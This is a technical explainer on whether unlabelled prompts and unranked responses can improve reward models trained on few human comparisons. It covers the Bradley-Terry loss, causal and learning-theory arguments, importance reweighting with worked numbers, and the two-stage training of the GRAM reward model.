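# Using unlabelled prompts to improve reward models trained on few human comparisons

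## Reward models, human comparisons and three kinds of unlabelled data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. It stands in for human judges, who cannot grade every response a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) list two other uses in *GRAM*: picking the best of several candidate responses (best-of-N sampling), and serving as a base that a developer adapts to a new task with a little more data.

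Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of an existing language model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe in which they replace the layers that predict the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number. They then train the resulting model on comparisons, which are human judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another.

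Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Prompts cost very little, and a language model can write any number of responses to them. When comparisons are few, semi-supervised methods try to make use of these unlabelled prompts and responses. Whether unlabelled prompts can change how a reward model ranks responses depends a good deal on what the unlabelled data contains, and papers in this field are imprecise about that.

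### Why comparisons are scarce

To collect comparisons, a developer shows people a prompt and two responses and asks which response is better. Some projects add a tie option or a graded scale for how much better one response is. Others ask people to rank four or more responses, and a ranking of four gives six pairs. In each case, the developer ends up with a list of examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

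Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), citing two earlier papers in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, report that each comparison takes an expert 5–10 minutes and costs $10–30. At those prices, 61,135 comparisons (the size of UltraFeedback, a dataset they train on) would cost about $0.6–1.8 million. Casual judgements about everyday chat presumably cost much less.

A bigger budget would not remove the problem entirely, because users would still write prompts outside the domains the labellers covered. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes gathering comparisons for every possible domain as impractical. The shortage is worse for personalised reward models, which are meant to capture one user's taste, because only that user can supply the labels. One experiment in *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used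 25 comparisons for each user in the training set and 12 for each new user.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists people, language-model judges and automatic checks against a known answer as sources of labels. Xu and colleagues (October 2026) still describe human comparison of two responses as the common way to learn preferences, but they cite papers from 2017 to 2022 rather than current figures from developers.

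### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison records who won, not a score. To get from one to the other, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. Write r(x, a) for the reward model's score for response a to prompt x. The margin between responses a and b is

m = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

and the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring a to b is the logistic function of that margin:

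P(a preferred to b) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of zero gives 50%. A margin of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, gives 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, and a margin of −1.386 gives 20%. The formula does not show whether an 80% prediction means that each person leans fairly clearly towards a, or that four people in five are certain of a and the fifth is certain of b.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements likely. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(m), where m is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the reward model gives response a an 80% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.22 if the labeller chose a and 1.61 if the labeller chose b. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to m is one minus the probability that the model gave to the response actually chosen, which is 0.2 if that was a and 0.8 if it was b. The model therefore learns little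 from comparisons it already orders correctly and confidently. Since only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone cancels, which limits what a bare prompt can do.

A scoring model of this kind scores each response separately and then compares the scores. A pairwise model instead takes the prompt and both responses as one input and predicts the winner directly. He et al. and Wang et al. both use an ordinary language model for this, instructing it to output "A" or "B" for the better response. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct letter. If only these two letters are considered, that probability is a logistic function of the difference between the model's raw outputs for A and B, so the training calculation is much like that of a scoring model.

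A scoring model always ranks responses consistently, whereas a pairwise model can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A pairwise model may also favour whichever response comes first. To counter this, He and colleagues shuffle the order during training. When Wang and colleagues need a score for one response, they have the language model write a reference response, compare the two in both orders and average the probability that the response being scored wins.

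They also compared how well the two designs generalise, training each on sets of 400,000 and 40,000 comparisons from a public collection. The scoring model did better on 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same collection, and the pairwise model did better on about 3,000 from a different source. They call the result preliminary, but it matters for semi-supervised work because a reward model trained on few comparisons will mostly be used on prompts unlike those in its training data.

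### Bare prompts, unranked pairs and single responses

Authors write "unlabelled" for three sorts of data.

A bare prompt has no response or human judgement attached. A log of user questions without the answers, for example, is a set of bare prompts and contains no information about what a good answer looks like. The Bradley-Terry loss requires at least two responses to each prompt and a judgement of which is better, so these must be produced first. Lee and colleagues put Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), a method by Kim and colleagues, among the methods that use bare prompts. In SPA, the policy generates responses to new prompts and then labels them.

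An unranked pair is a prompt with two responses that no human has compared. A reward model can already compute a margin between the responses, so only the human comparison is missing. Most papers on semi-supervised reward modelling, including those by He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, use "unlabelled" to describe such pairs.

A single response is a prompt paired with only one response. Datasets of questions and model answers, which developers use to teach language models by imitation, have this form. A single response has a score but no margin, so a method has to compare the score with something other than a second response's score. Lee and colleagues estimate a threshold from the labelled comparisons and treat a response above it as a winner and one below it as a loser. In the setting with the least labelled data, they had 611 comparisons and 20,786 single responses. Xu and colleagues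 first make scores from different prompts comparable, then fit a separate mapping from score to label for each user.

Developers can turn one kind of unlabelled data into another with some extra computation. Lee and colleagues, for example, generated one additional response per prompt to make unranked pairs, so that they could run He and colleagues' method as a baseline on their own data. Because the kinds can be converted in this way, a reported gain from "unlabelled data" could come from the prompts, the responses or the model that wrote the responses, and it is hard to tell which.

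The unranked pairs in the experiments also came from labelled datasets. For their experiments, He and colleagues took a mixture of eight public datasets with some 700,000 labelled comparisons, kept the labels on a quarter of it for one model and a sixteenth for another, and hid the rest. Wang and colleagues likewise took 400,000 labelled comparisons and ignored the labels in their first training stage. Somebody had assembled those pairs for comparison, and many of them probably contain a response that is plainly better. A developer who starts from bare prompts can't assume this of the pairs a policy will produce, so a good result with hidden labels is an optimistic guide to what bare prompts would give.

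### Semi-supervised learning and its assumptions

Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. Its most familiar form is self-training, which *West-of-N* (2024) traces to work from 1965. A model learns from the labelled set and then labels the unlabelled examples. These labels, called pseudo-labels, are then used as training data as if a human had given them.

Unlabelled examples only show which inputs occur and how often. To learn about labels from them, a method has to assume some connection between the distribution of inputs and their labels, and two such assumptions are standard.

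The manifold assumption is that scores change slowly along the regions where the data lie. In practice, these are regions of embeddings, vectors that represent texts so that similar texts sit close together. If people prefer the short answer to one question about resetting a password, then under this assumption they should also prefer the short answer to a near-identical question, and unlabelled questions in between help to show that the two belong together. The assumption fails when a small change in wording reverses the judgement. For example, a response with one wrong digit in a dosage may have almost the same embedding as the correct response.

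The low-density assumption is that few data points lie near the boundary between the two possible labels. For comparisons, the labels are "first response better" and "second response better", and the boundary is a margin of zero. The assumption therefore means that near-ties are rare, and a method that relies on it will push the margins of uncertain pairs away from zero in one direction or the other. The assumption seems reasonable if one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, but much less so if both come from the same policy, since two attempts by one model are often about equally good.

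Paul Christiano brought the idea into AI safety in 2016 with his writing on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems that he co-wrote, draws on his informal essay in its section on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when thoroughly checking everything it does is impractical. It describes an agent that sees its reward on a small fraction of episodes but has to perform well on all of them. The agent could discard the unlabelled episodes and learn slowly from the rest. The hope is that using them would let it learn almost as fast as if every episode had a reward. One suggested approach is semi-supervised reward learning, which uses standard semi-supervised techniques to train a model that predicts the reward. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, also by Christiano, treats combining human feedback with labelled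 and unlabelled data as a standard machine-learning problem that matters for AI control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. However, an unlabelled episode includes what the agent did, so it is closer to a single response than to a prompt alone.

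### How researchers score the results

The most direct test of a reward model is to hold some comparisons back from training and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. The test ignores the size of the margin between the two scores, so a correct answer with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one with a margin of 5. Disagreement between people also limits how high accuracy can go, and Lambert and colleagues put that limit between 60 and 70% on some older test sets.

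Their own benchmark, RewardBench, is meant to avoid this by using pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. It has 2,985 trios in four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning). He and colleagues report results on it, as do Wang and colleagues. Small gains in a single category should be treated with caution because the samples can be small. The harder chat category has 456 trios, so at an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of a little over two percentage points.

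The successor, RewardBench 2, requires the reward model to pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly real user prompts not used in earlier tests, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One domain, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers. Its score does depend on the size of margins, because the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones.

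High accuracy on a benchmark is useful only if the reward model also performs well in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Benchmark scores roughly identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of fine-tuned models. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3, and reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve it even when they scored near the top of the benchmark, although both lines come from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

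*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), however, found that scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with policy results among the top models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still treats the link between benchmark scores and policy results as a fundamental question. Its own benchmark has weak rank correlations with best-of-N results (0.26) and PPO results (0.37), though these are higher than for the two alternatives it tested.

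Some papers therefore evaluate the final policy instead, using its win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, rates the policy's response above a reference model's. This is closer to what developers care about, but it tests the reward model only indirectly, since the result also depends on the optimiser and the judge's preferences.

Lee and colleagues' method has no separate reward model. It derives the reward from the probability that the policy gives to a response, so a higher win rate could mean that the ordering of responses improved or only that the policy learned the style of the extra text. As a control, they trained a policy on the same comparisons with a standard preference method and also trained it to imitate all the unlabelled responses. With 1% of the UltraFeedback labels, the control reached a win rate of 26.5% after correction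 for response length, against 26.7% for their method. Without the correction, the figures were 17.0% and 18.1%.

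## When a prompt nobody has judged can change the ordering

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on a few thousand comparisons and then obtains a million user prompts without responses. Under the usual training method, those prompts cannot change how the reward model orders any two responses. This is partly because of the algebra and partly because of an assumption about where judgements come from, and a method that uses bare prompts has to get around both.

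### Why a bare prompt drops out of training

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margin, so any part of the score that comes from the prompt alone cancels. If the developer adds a quantity c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, the margin between responses a and b becomes

r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

which is the old margin, so the ordering stays the same. The quantity c(x) could reflect how common a prompt is, or how difficult, and none of that would affect which response comes out on top. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make use of this freedom. They require the scores of all possible responses to a prompt to add up to zero, which pins the scores down without ruling out any pattern of preferences.

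The likelihood of the human judgements is a product with one factor, σ(m), for each comparison, where m is the margin. A bare prompt has no margin, so it contributes no factor. The developer could add a model of which prompts users send, with parameters θ, and each prompt would then contribute a factor p(x | θ). But that factor doesn't depend on the reward model's parameters, φ, so the extra prompts don't change the best-fitting φ.

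There is a possible loophole here. Evidence about θ could still bear on φ if the developer already believed that the two were connected. Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, work out when this happens. In the notation of reward modelling, Bayes' theorem gives

p(φ, θ | data) ∝ p(φ, θ) × p(judgements | texts, φ) × p(texts | θ)

If the prior beliefs about φ and θ are independent, so that p(φ, θ) = p(φ) p(θ), the right-hand side splits into one part with only φ and another with only θ. The unlabelled texts appear only in the θ part. Discovering that most users ask about code would then change the developer's beliefs about what users ask, but not about which answers they like. Unranked pairs of responses don't help with this either, since they only add evidence about which texts exist.

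The split fails if φ and θ share parameters. Liang and colleagues illustrate this by simulating 175 points from a mixture of three bell-shaped clusters and predicting y from x. They hide the y values of all points with x outside the range −1 to 1. A model fitted only to the labelled points predicts poorly outside that range. Adding the unlabelled x values helps to locate the clusters, which determine the predictions, so the fitted curve moves much closer to the one from the full data. This case is favourable because they generated the data from the same kind of model they fitted. A developer with a log of prompts has no guarantee that the prompts and the preferences have a common structure.

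### Whether texts and judgements share a cause

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give a causal reason to assume independent priors. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. If a model predicts the effect from the cause, more examples of causes without their effects therefore reveal nothing about the mechanism, and semi-supervised learning does not help.

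Unlabelled inputs can help when a program predicts a cause from its effect. A program that reads handwriting does this, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of the 7. The distribution of images depends on both which digits people intend and how they write them, so unlabelled images can help to separate one digit from another. The manifold and low-density assumptions both describe this kind of link between inputs and labels.

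A labeller reads a prompt and two responses before judging, so the text is a cause of the judgement. If that were the only link between them, unlabelled text would not be expected to help, but people with preferences also wrote much of the text. Someone answering a question on a forum tries to write what readers will like, and a user who is tired of long answers may add "keep it short" to the prompt. A taste that writers and labellers share then affects both the text and the judgement. Schölkopf and colleagues call such cases confounded and group them with the ones where unlabelled inputs may help. A policy's responses presumably reflect some of these shared tastes, since the policy learned from human writing, whereas prompts that a program assembled from templates would reflect them less.

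Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies. They sorted the datasets by hand according to whether the inputs mainly cause the label, then checked where unlabelled data had helped. In the regression study, it reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target causes some of the inputs (p = 0.0156). On the nine where the inputs cause the target, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). The test cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0156 with seven datasets, so the result is as strong as it could be for that sample, but the sample is tiny. The two classification studies show the same pattern, but they include only one and three datasets where the inputs cause the label. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the sorting as subjective and the analysis as preliminary.

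A later review, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), reports that similar results hold in natural language processing. Applying the argument to a particular dataset is harder. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, points out that one doesn't always know whether an input is a cause or an effect. In medicine it is often clear, because a risk factor precedes the illness and a symptom follows it, and the survey describes a method by von Kügelgen and colleagues that uses unlabelled data only for the symptoms. A prompt is harder to classify, because the same sentence can express what the user wants and also cause the labeller to prefer one response. The causal argument therefore gives reason to doubt that unlabelled text helps much with preferences, but doesn't rule out that it could.

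### Routes back to the ordering

Bare prompts can change the ordering only if they are used in training the reward model. They can enter through the representation or through the regulariser, the penalty that steers training towards some scoring functions over others. If the developer trains the embeddings on the prompts, or penalises the reward model for treating similar prompts differently, the prior on φ depends on the prompts and the independence argument no longer applies.

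The developer can also have a policy write responses to the prompts and a model label the resulting pairs. These pseudo-labels add factors to the likelihood, but the new information comes from the policy and the labelling model.

Reweighting uses only the comparisons already collected and how often each kind of prompt occurs. Because it needs no new responses or labels, it is the simplest case of a prompt alone changing an ordering.

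### Reweighting comparisons to match real use

Luo and colleagues judge a reward model by its regret, which is the true reward of the best response to a prompt minus the true reward of the response the model ranks first, averaged over the distribution of prompts. Unlabelled prompts from real users reveal that distribution. They show where mistakes would matter most, though not which response is better. This is useful when a reward model can't get everything right.

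Importance weighting builds this into training. The developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by

weight(x) = (share of prompts like x in real use) / (share of prompts like x among the comparisons)

so that the weighted comparisons have the same mix of prompts as real use.

Suppose that a developer has 100 comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter response. On 80 chat prompts, people preferred the longer response every time, and on 20 coding prompts they preferred the shorter. The reward model has length as its only feature: it gives the longer response a score of w and the shorter one a score of 0. The margin of the longer over the shorter response is then w on every prompt, and the log-likelihood is

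80 log σ(w) + 20 log σ(−w)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 80(1 − σ(w)) = 20σ(w), so σ(w) = 0.8 and w = ln 4 = 1.386. Because w is positive, the reward model ranks the longer response first on every prompt.

The developer then looks at a log of bare prompts and finds that real use is 20% chat and 80% coding.

| Prompts | Comparisons | Preferred response | Share of real use | Weight | Weighted count |
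|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80 | Longer | 20% | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20 |
| Coding | 20 | Shorter | 80% | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 80 |

The weighted log-likelihood is 20 log σ(w) + 80 log σ(−w), which peaks at σ(w) = 0.2, or w = −1.386. The ordering of every pair has reversed, although nobody has judged any new responses.

If people's preferences in real use are as uniform as in the sample, the original reward model orders 20% of pairs correctly and the reweighted one orders 80% correctly. On chat prompts, however, the reward model goes from always right to always wrong. The bare prompts added no information about chat or coding preferences and only changed which group's pairs the model gets wrong.

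A developer can estimate the weights for real prompts, which aren't sorted into two topics, by training a classifier to distinguish the bare prompts in the log from the prompts in the comparisons. With a classifier trained on equal numbers of each, a prompt's weight is the estimated odds that it came from the log. For a coding prompt in the example, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, which again gives a weight of 4.

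Reweighting assumes that people judge the same responses to the same prompt in the same way during labelling and in real use. Schölkopf and colleagues' independence assumption supports this, since under it a change in the mix of prompts gives no reason to expect a change in how people judge responses. The same assumption makes unlabelled prompts useless for learning what people prefer, even though it justifies using them to reweight. The comparisons must also include every kind of prompt that matters, because no choice of weights can make up for a complete lack of medical prompts, for example.

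Large weights also make the result less reliable. This is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, it is 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 / 325, or about 31, so the 100 weighted comparisons are about as reliable as 31 unweighted ones. With 97 chat comparisons and 3 coding ones, the effective sample size would fall to about 5.

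A more flexible reward model would not have needed the weights. Suppose that it has one length weight for chat, w_chat, and another for coding, w_code. The log-likelihood is then

80 log σ(w_chat) + 20 log σ(−w_code)

and multiplying the chat term by 0.25 and the coding term by 4 does not change which value of w_chat or w_code is best. Because the judgements are unanimous, training pushes w_chat up and w_code down until the developer stops it or a penalty does, and both have the right sign throughout. If only 72 of the 80 chat judgements had favoured the longer response, w_chat would settle at ln 9 = 2.197 with or without reweighting, since the weight multiplies the 72 and the other 8 alike. Reweighting changes the ordering in the one-feature model only because that model has to compromise between the two groups.

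A reward model built from a language model can represent topic and length together, so reweighting should make little difference when there are plenty of coding comparisons. The effect is less clear when there are few. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning from finite data can favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common, even if they fit badly elsewhere. A reward model that has seen 3 coding comparisons among 100 might well learn to score longer responses higher on every topic. Reweighting could correct that, but the correction would depend on three judgements, so the method tends to be least reliable where it could help most.

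### What the general theorems prove

Reweighting requires no assumption about how preferences relate to the distribution of prompts. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, ask how much unlabelled data can help with learning the labels themselves without such an assumption. They let the semi-supervised learner know the distribution of unlabelled inputs perfectly. They then count the labelled examples that it and a supervised learner each need to come within ε of the lowest possible error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, under worst-case labels.

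Their sharpest result is for thresholds on a line, where every point up to some unknown value has one label and every point beyond it has the other. They assume that some threshold fits the labels perfectly and that the inputs have a continuous density. An ordinary learner then needs at most

ln(1/δ) / ε

labelled examples, and a learner that knows the distribution needs at most

ln(1/δ) / (2ε) + ln 2 / (2ε)

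The ordinary learner places the threshold at the last point with the first label. The learner that knows the distribution places it further along, at the point that splits the probability in the gap between the two labels in half. To be 95% sure of an error below 5%, the ordinary learner needs 60 labelled examples and the other needs 37. The paper also proves that no semi-supervised method can do much better than this when the allowed error is small, so knowing the distribution saves at most about half the labels.

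When no threshold fits perfectly, both kinds of learner need a number of examples proportional to ln(1/δ) / ε², and knowing the unlabelled distribution reduces that number by at most a constant factor. The same holds if the first label covers a union of up to d intervals, where the number is proportional to (2d + ln(1/δ)) / ε². Ben-David and colleagues conjecture that such a constant limit exists for every class of prediction rules, but they prove it only for these simple ones. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) announces a result in the opposite direction. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) still describes the conditions for improvement as not fully understood.

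A reward model is very different from a threshold on a line, so the factor of two doesn't transfer. Using unlabelled prompts still requires some assumption that connects labels to inputs, but that assumption may help a supervised learner just as much. Luo and colleagues give an example, though they don't discuss semi-supervised learning. They show that a given error in the scores leads to less regret if people clearly prefer the best response on most prompts. Without this condition, their bound on regret is proportional to the squared error in the scores raised to the power of 1/3, and the power rises towards 1 as preferences become clearer. This gain applies to any method of estimating the scores, so clear preferences alone are not a reason to collect unlabelled data.

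It is also not enough for the data to fall into clean groups. Ben-David and colleagues consider two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and 2, with a different label for each. The best boundary is at 1, but the combined data is densest there, so a method that puts the boundary in a sparse region would move it away from 1. Pairs from a single policy could easily look like this because they include many near-ties. In another of their examples, a boundary at the sparsest point makes twice as many errors as the best boundary.

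They also examine a strong version of the cluster assumption, in which all points in a connected dense region have the same best label. Up to constants, a semi-supervised learner could reduce the number of labels it needs by at most a factor equal to the number of dimensions of the data. They present this as a limitation, which it is in two or three dimensions. But embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, and the bound then allows a very large reduction, although it doesn't show that the reduction is achievable.

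*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) identifies conditions under which unlabelled data does help. The paper assumes that the inputs come from a finite number of groups, each occupying a connected region with a reasonably regular boundary, and that the density of each group is smooth and stays between fixed limits. It also assumes that the quantity to predict varies smoothly within each region but can jump at the boundaries. Whether unlabelled data helps then depends on how the separation between regions, or the width of their overlap, compares with the typical spacing between data points.

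Unlabelled data helps when the gap between regions is too small to detect with the labelled points but large enough to detect with the unlabelled ones. If the gap is wider, the labelled points are already enough to tell the regions apart, and if it is narrower, even the unlabelled points are not enough. Overlapping regions are more favourable because the extra data helps whenever the overlap is wide enough to detect with the unlabelled points.

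With n labelled points, d dimensions and smoothness α, the squared error in the helpful cases is proportional to n^(−2α/(2α+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. No supervised method can guarantee a better rate than n^(−1/d). For 100 labelled points in two dimensions with α = 2 (roughly, a function with two bounded derivatives), the two rates are about 0.046 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem requires many more than n^(2d) unlabelled points, which in this small example means many more than 100 million. At the dimension of a typical embedding, the number is impossibly large, so nobody can cite the theorem as a guarantee for a real reward model. But the requirement is a sufficient condition for a worst-case guarantee, so practical methods may need far fewer points, particularly if the embeddings of real prompts vary in only a few directions.

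The chat and coding example does show how the theorem could apply to bare prompts. Suppose the task is to predict how likely people are to prefer the longer of two responses to a given prompt. That probability depends only on the prompt, so bare prompts are the unlabelled inputs that Singh and colleagues have in mind. If chat and coding prompts form separate groups, the gap between them could be detectable in a large log of prompts but not in 100 labelled ones. A method that used the gap would stop applying chat preferences to coding prompts. Unlike reweighting, this would improve the ordering for one group without making it worse for the other. The method would still need some coding comparisons to determine what coders prefer, and it would work only if preferences change at the gap between the groups.

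### From compared to uncompared responses

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory specific to reward models. It fixes a single prompt and does not model the distribution of prompts, so its results concern unlabelled responses rather than prompts alone.

The method represents every possible response to the prompt as a point in a network with two kinds of link. A comparison link joins two responses that a labeller has compared. A similarity link joins two responses that the pretrained language model represents in similar ways, which makes their rewards related even before anyone has judged them. Each link gives an uncertain estimate of the difference between the two rewards. The expected difference is zero for a similarity link, and for a comparison link it is the strength of preference that the labeller recorded.

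One can estimate the margin between two responses that nobody has compared by following a path of links between them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the variances along the path add up if each step is independent of the earlier ones given the response where it starts. Suppose that response a resembles c, response b resembles d, and a labeller has compared c with d. If the comparison has logistic noise with a scale of 1, its variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. If each similarity link has a variance of 1, the path from a to b has a total variance of 5.29. A path with two comparisons and three similarity links has a variance of 9.58. Comparisons can therefore inform estimates for responses that nobody has judged, but each added link makes the estimate less certain.

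They measure the quality of a set of comparisons by the variance of the best path between two responses, averaged over random pairs. Their proof divides the responses into clusters. A path follows similarity links within a cluster and uses comparisons to jump between clusters. The number of jumps grows slowly. With 10,000 random comparisons among 500 clusters, the formula gives log 500 / log 20, or about two jumps, up to a constant factor.

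The main theorem compares two ways of producing responses for labelling: the policy either writes each response independently or branches the responses from shared openings, like a tree. When responses are very diverse and the similarity links are uncertain, the tree's upper bound on the average variance is smaller by a factor that grows a little more slowly than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the links become almost certain, independent responses have the smaller bound, and in the remaining cases the two bounds are equal. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a design's actual variance is lower.

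Qiu and colleagues built datasets of about 20,000 pairs for each design and trained policies with PPO. The policies from the tree design won 74% of the time on conversation, 63% on mathematics problems and 58% on dialogue summaries. GPT-4 both labelled the preferences and judged the winners, so neither step used human preferences. For the tree design, GPT-4 also received the shared opening as context, to focus it on the part that differed. Part of the gain may therefore come from easier labelling rather than the shape of the dataset. Every pair in both designs had a label, so the experiments don't measure the value of unlabelled responses.

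Qiu and colleagues extend the network to real reward models by analogy. They argue that training satisfies all the comparisons jointly and so amounts to something like finding the best paths, but they don't prove that a neural network does this. If the analogy holds, collecting another unranked response adds no links and shortens no paths, because the network already contains every possible response and the pretrained language model fixes the similarity links in advance. Unlabelled responses can then improve the ordering only if the developer uses them to change the similarity links, which means changing how the model represents text.

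## Learning representations from unranked responses

A reward model can first learn features from unranked responses alone, for example by predicting them word by word. A few human comparisons then determine which direction in the feature space counts as better. The unranked responses contain no judgements, but the features learned from them can change which other responses a judgement generalizes to, and so how the model ranks those responses.

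### A two-feature example

Suppose that a reward model has only two features to go on: how much working a response shows and how long it is, both in standard units. The score is a weighted sum of the two:

r = w_work × working + w_length × length

A labeller has compared two responses of equal length and chosen the one that shows one more unit of working. Their features differ by (1, 0), so the margin between them is w_work. The developer now wants to rank two responses that show equal working but differ by one unit in length. Their features differ by (0, 1), so the margin is w_length.

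The comparison contains no information about w_length. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent moves them along the feature difference (1, 0), so w_length stays at zero. The result is also the shortest weight vector that gives the labelled pair its margin (the smallest-norm solution). These weights give the new pair a margin of zero, which is a tie.

Now suppose that the developer also has thousands of unranked responses, and that the ones with more working are nearly always longer. Most of the variation then lies along the direction (1, 1). Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most, would replace the two features with one:

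z = (working + length) / √2

The reward model now has a single weight, v. The labelled pair and the new pair each differ by 1/√2 in z, so both have a margin of v/√2. If the model gives the labeller's choice an 80% chance of winning, it also gives the longer response in the new pair an 80% chance. Using the unranked responses has turned a tie into a confident preference for the longer response. This is a length bias, a common fault in reward models, because nobody has expressed a preference for longer responses.

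More comparisons can't fix this representation. If a labeller chooses the shorter response in the new pair, the two judgements push v equally in opposite directions, so v settles at zero and both pairs become ties.

A gentler method keeps both features but penalizes the model less for using directions in which responses vary a lot. Suppose each feature has variance 1 among the unranked responses and the two have correlation ρ. The developer can add a penalty proportional to wᵀΣ⁻¹w to the loss, where Σ is the features' covariance matrix. With the single labelled pair, the best weights are then proportional to (1, ρ), so the new pair's margin is ρ times that of the labelled pair. If the labelled pair has a margin of 1.386 (80%) and ρ is 0.9, the new pair has a margin of 1.248, and the longer response has a 78% chance of being preferred.

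If the unranked responses came from a model that pads its answers when it has little working to show, ρ might be −0.9. The longer response would then have a 22% chance of being preferred. The same human judgement therefore gives opposite orderings of the new pair, depending on which unranked responses the developer collected.

The representation needs to capture how responses to the same prompt differ. Texts in a large collection usually differ most in topic, but responses to one prompt mostly share a topic. A representation that captures little besides topic would therefore leave most margins near zero.

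### How GRAM learns from pairs without labels

Wang and colleagues apply the two-stage idea to a language model to build GRAM, a pairwise reward model. They start from instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the model receives a prompt x and learns to write two responses, a and then b, that came with it in the dataset. The loss is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, which splits into two parts:

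−log π(a, b | x) = −log π(a | x) − log π(b | x, a)

The term for a is ordinary imitation, as in instruction tuning. The term for b is new, because the model has to predict one response given another. Neither term depends on which response is better, and a developer can swap a and b to get more training examples.

Wang and colleagues argue that in any unranked pair of responses, either one is better or the two are about equal, and that learning to produce such pairs teaches the model features that distinguish these cases. Their argument is more a motivation than a proof, because the derivation starts with the distance between the model's features and a set of ideal ones, which nobody can observe, and then replaces that distance with the probability of the text.

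In the second stage, Wang and colleagues train the model on human comparisons in the usual pairwise way and add label smoothing, which treats each judgement as slightly uncertain. The margin m is now the model's raw output for the letter A minus its raw output for B. If the labeller chose A, label smoothing gives B a small share ε of the target:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Since σ(−m) = σ(m) × e^(−m), log σ(−m) is equal to log σ(m) − m. Substituting this gives

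loss = −log σ(m) + εm

which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the margin. Without the penalty, the loss on a single comparison keeps falling as m grows. With it, the loss is lowest at σ(m) = 1 − ε. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the model stops at 90% confidence, or a margin of ln 9 = 2.197.

### What the unranked pairs contributed to GRAM

On RewardBench, the 8B version of GRAM scored 85.1%. A generative baseline, the same kind of pairwise model without the first stage or label smoothing, scored 80.0%. Label smoothing uses no unlabelled data, so its effect has to be separated from that of the first stage, which the 3B model's results make possible.

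| 3B model, RewardBench accuracy | No label smoothing | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| First stage, then comparisons | 82.1% | 83.6% |

Most of GRAM's advantage comes from the first stage, which adds 3.3 points without label smoothing and 3.4 with it. Label smoothing adds about 1.5 points with or without the first stage.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Skipping the first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. Keeping it but removing the term for b lowered the score by 1.9 points, so plain imitation of one response per prompt gave about half the benefit. They also report that GRAM did comparably well with the first stage alone and no comparisons. An instruction-tuned Llama model can already judge responses when asked, so this doesn't mean that unranked pairs can reveal which response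 is better.

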